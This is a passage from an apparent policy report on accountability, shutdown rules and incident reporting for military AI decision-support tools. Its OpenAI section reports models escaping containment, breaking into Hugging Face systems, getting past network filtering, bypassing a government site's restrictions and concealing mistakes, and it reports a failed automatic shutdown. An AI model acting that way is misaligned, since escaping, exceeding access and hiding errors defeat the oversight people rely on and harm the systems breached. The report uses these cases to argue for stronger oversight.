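### Who may stop the tool

If only a senior commander can stop the tool, an analyst who sees it flagging schools has to persuade several people first. If anyone can shut it down for good, one false alarm could leave a unit without help. A force can avoid both problems by letting junior staff impose small, temporary limits and reserving longer suspensions for senior officers. These rules for the site-ranking tool are invented:

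| Evidence | Who acts | What stops | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag on a school or clinic gets past the first review | Any analyst | All flags on that type of building | A recent picture and a second source for each site |
| 10 or more errors in 100 checked sites | The duty officer | Use of any flag without a second review | Two independent reviews while analysts check a new sample |
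| The new sample also has 10 or more errors, or the supplier has changed the model without notice | The officer responsible for the tool | The current version | The last approved version, if it passes the same check |
| The tool stops recording its outputs | Software, automatically | All new flags | Analysts search priority areas without the tool |

None of these rules requires proof of what caused the fault, since finding the cause may take weeks. Restarting the tool should be harder than stopping it. Someone who does not depend on its output should decide whether to restart it, based on evidence that the fault is gone.

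A fallback matters because, if the force stops using the tool, analysts would probably find far fewer military sites in the same time. An officer with no fallback has a strong reason to ignore the alarm. The force should practise working without the tool so that the fallback works when needed.

### OpenAI's pause and halt system

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that an automatic shutdown can fail even when monitoring works. In July its models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

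On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the network's filtering and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

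OpenAI suspended the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A Japanese news article, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), reports that the pause ended on 1 October, after the company had added two independent layers of blocking. OpenAI set the condition for resuming and also judged whether it had met it.

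The company now has a central halt system for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down. According to 日本時事新聞, it works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on researchers to build a stop function into their programs. But the 35 seconds are counted from the decision, not the alert, and in September most of the delay came after the alert.

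A military force could copy the central switch and its independence from individual programs. It should use drills to time how long it takes from the error until the system actually stops. The force also has to control the switch rather than leave it to the supplier, because a supplier may be unable to reach a model on a classified network, as Anthropic showed in court.

The automatic stop suits an intelligence tool better than a missile defence system, where a shutdown during an attack could kill the people it protects. Stopping a model also does not undo the effects of what it has already produced. In the case of the Chinese ship, switching off the chatbot would not have turned the aircraft around. If the site-ranking tool has sent 40 bad flags to another database, the force must find and mark them there too.

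### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company showed video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had meant to show the video without explaining it, that a poor internet connection disrupted it, and that they never pointed out the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The state learned of it from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on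 24 October.

Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also omitted the dragging. The company agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. It later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

When Cruise left out the dragging, it withheld the part of the event that regulators most needed to know about. The human driver had caused the first impact, but the dragging was the software's error and could recur in other cars. A military buyer should therefore require the supplier to hand over the raw data and an account of events up to the point where the system is safe, and to have a named person confirm that the account is complete. Regulators caught Cruise partly because a second agency had the facts. On a classified network there may be no second agency, so the force should store its own copy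 of the logs.

### Four ways of reporting

Some industries and armed forces already have reporting duties that a buyer could adapt.

| System | What people report | Protection for those who report | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reporting for automated vehicles | Companies must report certain crashes, the serious ones now generally within five days | Little; companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential | Fear of liability encourages brief accounts, and redactions hide details from other developers |
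| US aviation | Operators must report accidents; crews and others can report errors and hazards voluntarily | NASA removes names from voluntary reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty | Protection excludes crimes and accidents, and nobody knows how many errors go unreported |
| US military mishap investigations | Units report accidents that injure people or damage equipment | Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality; a separate legal investigation can lead to punishment | Other services, suppliers and the public may never see the safety findings |
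| US civilian-harm assessments | Units, journalists, aid groups and residents report possible harm | Little for troops who fear blame or residents who fear retaliation | Classified evidence, and investigators who seldom reach the site |

Civilian-harm assessments have the weakest record. In 2021 The New York Times examined more than 1,300 American assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The assessments recorded only one visit to a strike site and no finding of wrongdoing. If investigators rely on the military's own video and intelligence, they may repeat the mistake that led to the strike. The findings on Minab have not been published.

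AI companies have begun to report some failures voluntarily. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents, including cases in which models concealed mistakes or uploaded files to the public internet. Any employee may now flag a suspected case and, if overruled, appeal to senior leaders. The company aims to publish clear cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases take longer (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

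These deadlines are shorter than most official inquiries, but the earliest of the six incidents dated from the previous October. TechSpot reports that, in a separate case, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and the authorities learned of it only in September. A deadline helps only if the company finds the incident soon and begins the reporting period.

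#### Would protected or classified reporting help?

Protecting people who report incidents can ease their fear of blame. McGregor credits aviation with treating the first occurrence of a problem as a chance to learn, not a reason to punish. He suggests that companies have their in-house lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without creating extra liability. That could make the company's next product safer, but an outside buyer would learn nothing about the original failure.

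Blanket protection would be wrong when someone has lied or broken the law, as the Cruise case shows. The military's separate safety and legal investigations offer a better model. An analyst who approved flags without opening the pictures could admit it freely to safety investigators, while legal investigators would have to gather their own evidence. Some analysts will still keep quiet, because a commander may guess who spoke.

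Classified reports can keep the details of a failure secret, but they reach only people with clearance. A hospital using the same underlying model would not learn of the fault, and a unit could hide an embarrassing error as easily as a sensitive one. The force could publish a short version that explains how the fault occurs and under what conditions, but omits the place and the operation. For example, a notice that "the model labels fenced schools as military in overhead images" would warn other users without revealing a target, although an enemy might also exploit it.

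Governments and companies already share catalogues of software weaknesses, which offers a precedent for reporting AI incidents. McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents because the institutions exist and the politics are easier. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define types of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. A reporting system limited to security incidents would not have covered the outdated record at Minab, because that case involved no attack on the software.

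### Lessons identified and lessons learned

A report is only the first step in what armed forces call a lessons process. The *NATO Lessons Learned Handbook*, from the alliance's lessons centre in Lisbon, distinguishes a "lesson identified" from a "lesson learned". A lesson is identified when analysts have found the root cause of a problem, recommended a remedy and proposed who should carry it out. It is learned only when someone has made the change and, where necessary, checked that performance improved.

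Suppose analysts notice that the site-ranking tool often flags schools, which is only an observation. It becomes a lesson identified when they trace the flags to old labels in the training data and recommend that the supplier correct them. The force's leaders then have to approve and fund the work. If the supplier retrains the model and a new test on schools shows fewer false flags, the force has learned the lesson. A warning on a slide to "be careful with schools" would leave the process unfinished.

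OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a process that closely matches NATO's. Staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The evidence that the changes worked comes from the company itself.

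#### Lessons that agencies did not collect

Under White House guidance, American agencies are supposed to share what they learn about buying AI through a common online collection. In an April 2026 audit, GAO found that the Pentagon and three civilian agencies were not ready to do so because they did not systematically collect those lessons. Officials told the auditors they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

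The clearest example is the disaster agency FEMA. Its staff noticed weaknesses in its damage-assessment model, such as confusing different types of dwelling, but kept no record of them. GAO found that FEMA had chosen to keep the vendor for another 12 months, so colleagues elsewhere could have used the same contract after a disaster without knowing about these weaknesses. In NATO's terms, FEMA had useful observations but did not turn them into a "lesson identified".

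Abandoned projects can be just as informative. In January 2023, Veterans Affairs retired a tool for spotting signs of suicide risk in survey answers, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. The department recorded no lessons, even though it was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention.

Maven's officials developed useful practices, such as trying several vendors on small contracts before committing to larger ones. But the Pentagon had no process for passing them on to other offices, like one buying the site-ranking tool.

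All four agencies have promised to change their policies, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. The audit's web page lists all four recommendations as open, so GAO has not yet confirmed what any agency has done, though some may have started. Even a new policy would only ensure that officials record and share their lessons. GAO would have to look at later purchases to see whether anyone had used them.

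## Who sets the rules and who answers for failures

When a commercial AI product hurts someone, outsiders can press the company to fix it. A jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash, California suspended Cruise's permits, and customers and reporters can damage a company's reputation within days. Armed forces face similar pressures, but these are usually weaker, and much of the checking happens inside the organisation that made the mistake.

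### Military counterparts to courts, regulators and customers

Of the ways to hold commercial AI companies accountable, lawsuits carry over least well to military AI. American soldiers generally cannot sue their government for injuries connected with their service, and foreign civilians hurt in combat have almost no way to sue in American courts. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor can also usually avoid liability for a faulty military design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A commercial model bought off the shelf may not qualify for this protection, because the government never specified its design.

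Military law puts the responsibility on commanders instead. They can be criminally liable if they knew or should have known about war crimes by their subordinates and failed to prevent or punish them. But an honest mistake is usually not a crime. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital.

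AI makes it harder to establish what a commander should have known. Woodcock and Dorsey point out that decision-support systems spread knowledge across databases, models and screens, so it is hard to trace who had a piece of information and who ignored it. If the site-ranking tool flags a school, the warning might be in a supplier's test report that the purchasing office received but the commander never saw.

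The closest equivalent to a licensing regulator is the legal review of new weapons. Additional Protocol I requires its members, including Britain, to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but carries out similar reviews under its own policy. The reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon, and outsiders seldom learn what they decide. In 2023 the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular autonomous weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

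Inspectors and auditors can see records that journalists cannot, but they can only recommend changes. GAO recommended that the Pentagon assign someone to finish defining its AI workforce, and it still lists that recommendation as open, although the department sent a plan for doing so in August 2024. Legislators have more power because they control funding and write the laws, but they depend on the department for information, such as the unreleased findings on Minab.

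Soldiers cannot switch to a competitor as Tesla's customers can, but they can avoid a tool they distrust. Kane and Chaudhry expect them to do so if the department fields models without learning how those models fail. Allies also have some leverage. NATO's military command bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, so NATO members have a reason to ask for test results, though an ally that depends on American intelligence may not press hard for them.

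### Which American rules cover the site-ranking tool?

| Rule | Status | Does it cover the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Department policy | Almost certainly not, because the tool is not a weapon |
| AI Acceleration Strategy | Order from the Defense Secretary | Yes, but mainly to speed up its use |
| NSPM-11 | Order from the president | Yes, with general duties on reliability and testing |
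| 2026 defence authorisation act | Law | Partly, through rules on assessing AI models |
| Senate committee's 2027 text | Proposal | Probably, since it deals with military AI as well as weapons |

#### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must test a weapon against an enemy who adapts, and operators must be able to understand its controls and switch functions off. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

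Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official and later a co-author of the West Point aircraft study, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It also exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior approvals, including supervised systems that protect staffed bases and crewed ships from sudden attacks by firing at objects such as incoming missiles, not at people. Patriot and AEGIS do this sort of work, so the exemption covers a type of system that has already shot down friendly aircraft. Exempt weapons must still pass ordinary testing and legal review.

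One provision requires a new senior review if an updated weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what the officials approved. A buyer could copy this rule for the site-ranking tool.

The larger gap concerns software that helps people choose targets. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version of the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A system falls outside that definition if a person approves each target, even if each approval takes only a few seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening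 the existing definitions instead.

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to revise the directive. As of early December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

#### The AI Acceleration Strategy

The strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January requires vendors to help the department deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". If a vendor first gives notice of a new model on its release date, testing, security approval and installation must all fit within those 30 days. A vendor that asks for more time could lose the contract.

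The strategy also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 and the department's manual on testing AI are department policy, so under the strategy's wording the board could apparently waive parts of either. It cannot waive the operational and live-fire tests that Congress requires for certain weapons. But Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staff at the Pentagon's test office, which lost most of its posts in 2025, warned GAO that the armed services could use rapid prototyping to sidestep those tests.

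The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board and, under Directive 3000.09, oversees the standards for testing autonomous weapons during development. One official can therefore help set a testing standard and lead the body that waives it. The under secretary has also supervised the Pentagon's AI office since August 2025, when the office stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls that move "an effective demotion", though supporters of the move say it brings research and fielding closer together.

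#### NSPM-11

President Trump signed *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and commanders and agency heads remain answerable for protecting civil liberties.

Another provision requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The stated aim is to protect American troops, but the rule also gives purchasing officers a strong argument for demanding contracts that require notice of updates.

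Kane and Chaudhry are right that the memorandum provides no money for assurance, and no single office has overall charge of it. Specific officials are responsible for the work, though. The War Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. A separate policy on governing AI in national security systems was due within 90 days and should match the civilian rules as far as appropriate. If officials carry this out well, it could close much of the gap left by the federal purchasing guidance, which exempts national security systems.

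NSPM-11 also shows how easily a president can replace an earlier president's rules. It rescinded a 2024 memorandum and its guidance, which had banned some national-security uses of AI and required risk assessments for others. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the new text pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Nobody can sue to enforce NSPM-11, since it expressly creates no legal rights.

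#### Three people in ten posts

Someone has to turn these general duties into checks on actual systems. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. GAO reported the shortage in October, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The office may have hired people since, and test engineers and lawyers elsewhere do some of the same work. But three people could not closely examine even a small share of the AI tools in a department with 3 million staff, and filling all ten posts would help only a little.

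#### What Congress has added

Congress can make rules that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses and a steering committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The act also gives Congress more insight into the Pentagon's legal analysis of autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare. Each intelligence agency must also track the safety and effectiveness of its AI systems, so the site-ranking tool would face more scrutiny there than at an army headquarters.

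The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its text for 2027, which Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes. The committee would write the existing weapons review into law and require systems to:

- let human operators supervise and stop them;
- return to manual control if they fail;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

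The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, though the text does not stop it from choosing nuclear targets. Another section would require a study of whether using AI erodes soldiers' essential skills. The committee still urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

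The target records and the repository could matter most to a buyer. The records would help investigators in cases like Minab, and the next purchasing office could consult the repository.

The House version was less detailed and left more decisions to the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers had not resolved all their differences. Buyers should treat the Senate committee's safeguards as proposals until they are signed into law.

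A separate bill before the U.S. Congress, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, would require notice to the department when a model shows previously undisclosed dangerous behaviour, such as acting without authorisation. This requirement resembles the disclosure clause for the site-ranking tool, but because it would be law, each purchasing office would not have to negotiate it.

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

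Britain's directive on defence AI covers targeting aids, drones and office chatbots alike, so officials don't have to decide whether a piece of software is a weapon before they know which rules apply, as they do in America. It also requires each major defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for AI. However, the directive is only the defence ministry's own policy.

NATO's members agreed in 2021 on six principles for military AI: lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and reduction of bias. The alliance cannot punish a member that ignores them. The principles are more useful in joint purchases, where members can insist on common tests before they share a system.

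The European Union has the strictest general AI law of the three, but its AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, not who makes it, so if the supplier of the site-ranking tool also sells its image model to European insurers, the act can apply to the insurers' version. An armed force could then get some benefit from the act by asking for the technical documents that the supplier prepared for its civilian customers.

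### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

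Even a binding treaty might not cover the Maven Smart System, Gospel or Lavender. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, whereas these systems produce recommendations for people to approve. Governments could extend the rules to decision-support systems, but they would need a definition, and a broad one might include maps and spreadsheets. They would also have to agree on how to verify that people really reviewed the recommendations, when the evidence is in another country's classified logs.

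States might find it easier to agree on a narrower duty, such as recording who reviewed each recommended target, for how long and with what information. This duty would apply whatever the software is called, but outsiders would still have to trust states to keep honest records.

### Do armed forces need new rules?

Some lawyers and officials think existing law is enough if armed forces apply it. The law of war already requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, whether a person or a machine suggested it. If officers at Minab ignored warnings about old intelligence, they may have broken that rule, and no new AI law would be needed to hold them responsible.

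Woodcock and Dorsey agree that the existing duties still apply, but they worry that AI will change what people regard as feasible. They cite reports that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If a proper check takes 20 minutes per target, keeping up would require about 333 analysts working at once. A force with 20 analysts could argue that careful checks were not feasible, even though it created the problem by choosing that pace. The law works better if assessing what is feasible includes considering whether the force could generate fewer targets.

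Another approach is to adapt civilian risk rules, as NSPM-11 partly envisages. Much of the federal guidance on high-risk AI transfers easily, including testing before use, an assessment of likely effects, monitoring and training. The provisions on appeals do not transfer, because people in a building on a target list do not know it is listed and so cannot contest the decision, as someone wrongly refused a federal benefit can. A military force would need a substitute, such as an officer assigned to argue that a flagged site is civilian.

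Sullivan doubts that civilian rules will transfer with so little change, because those rules rely on outside scrutiny and slow adoption. He argues that the law of war should shape the design and development of at least high-stakes systems, so that they are "lawful by default". He also wants stronger reviews before systems are used, and these reviews must be able to work under secrecy. A design duty might require the site-ranking tool to hold back any site whose record is too old.

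The most promising proposal for decision-support systems is to extend to them some of the design requirements that Directive 3000.09 already sets for weapons. A safeguard in the software does not depend on a hurried analyst remembering it, and extending existing requirements would not be a radical step. But a military that licenses a finished model can apply the requirements only to the screens and filters around it.

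#### The cost of delay

The strongest objection to all of this is that process can also lead to deaths by delaying tools that protect people, such as one that finds missile launchers before they fire. Defense Secretary Hegseth has described barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks" rather than inconveniences, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Kane and Chaudhry want more assurance but still consider the removal of many old barriers overdue.

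Whether a review is worth the delay depends on two quantities:

deaths caused by delay = months of delay × deaths the tool would prevent per month

deaths prevented by review = chance of a serious fault × deaths the fault causes per month × months before anyone would notice it in use

Suppose the site-ranking tool would prevent 2 deaths a month. There is a 20 per cent chance it has a fault that would cause 3 deaths a month, and a three-month review would certainly find and fix the fault. All these numbers are invented.

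| Time before anyone would notice the fault in use | Expected deaths prevented by the review | Deaths caused by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 6 |
| 10 months | 6 | 6 |
| 24 months | 14.4 | 6 |

The review saves lives overall only if the fault would otherwise stay hidden for more than 10 months. If the review would catch only half of such faults, that threshold rises to 20 months. This favours quick fielding where failures are obvious, as with a jammed drone, and a review where they could stay hidden for years, as with a tool that flags schools. The calculation also counts all deaths equally, though delay may mostly endanger a force's own soldiers while a fault mostly endangers foreign civilians. A commander who answers only to those soldiers has a reason to skip the review even when it would save more people.

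Much of the delay is unrelated to safety. Stanley told Congress that his office had cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days. A force that saves a year on paperwork can add three months of testing and still field the tool nine months sooner.
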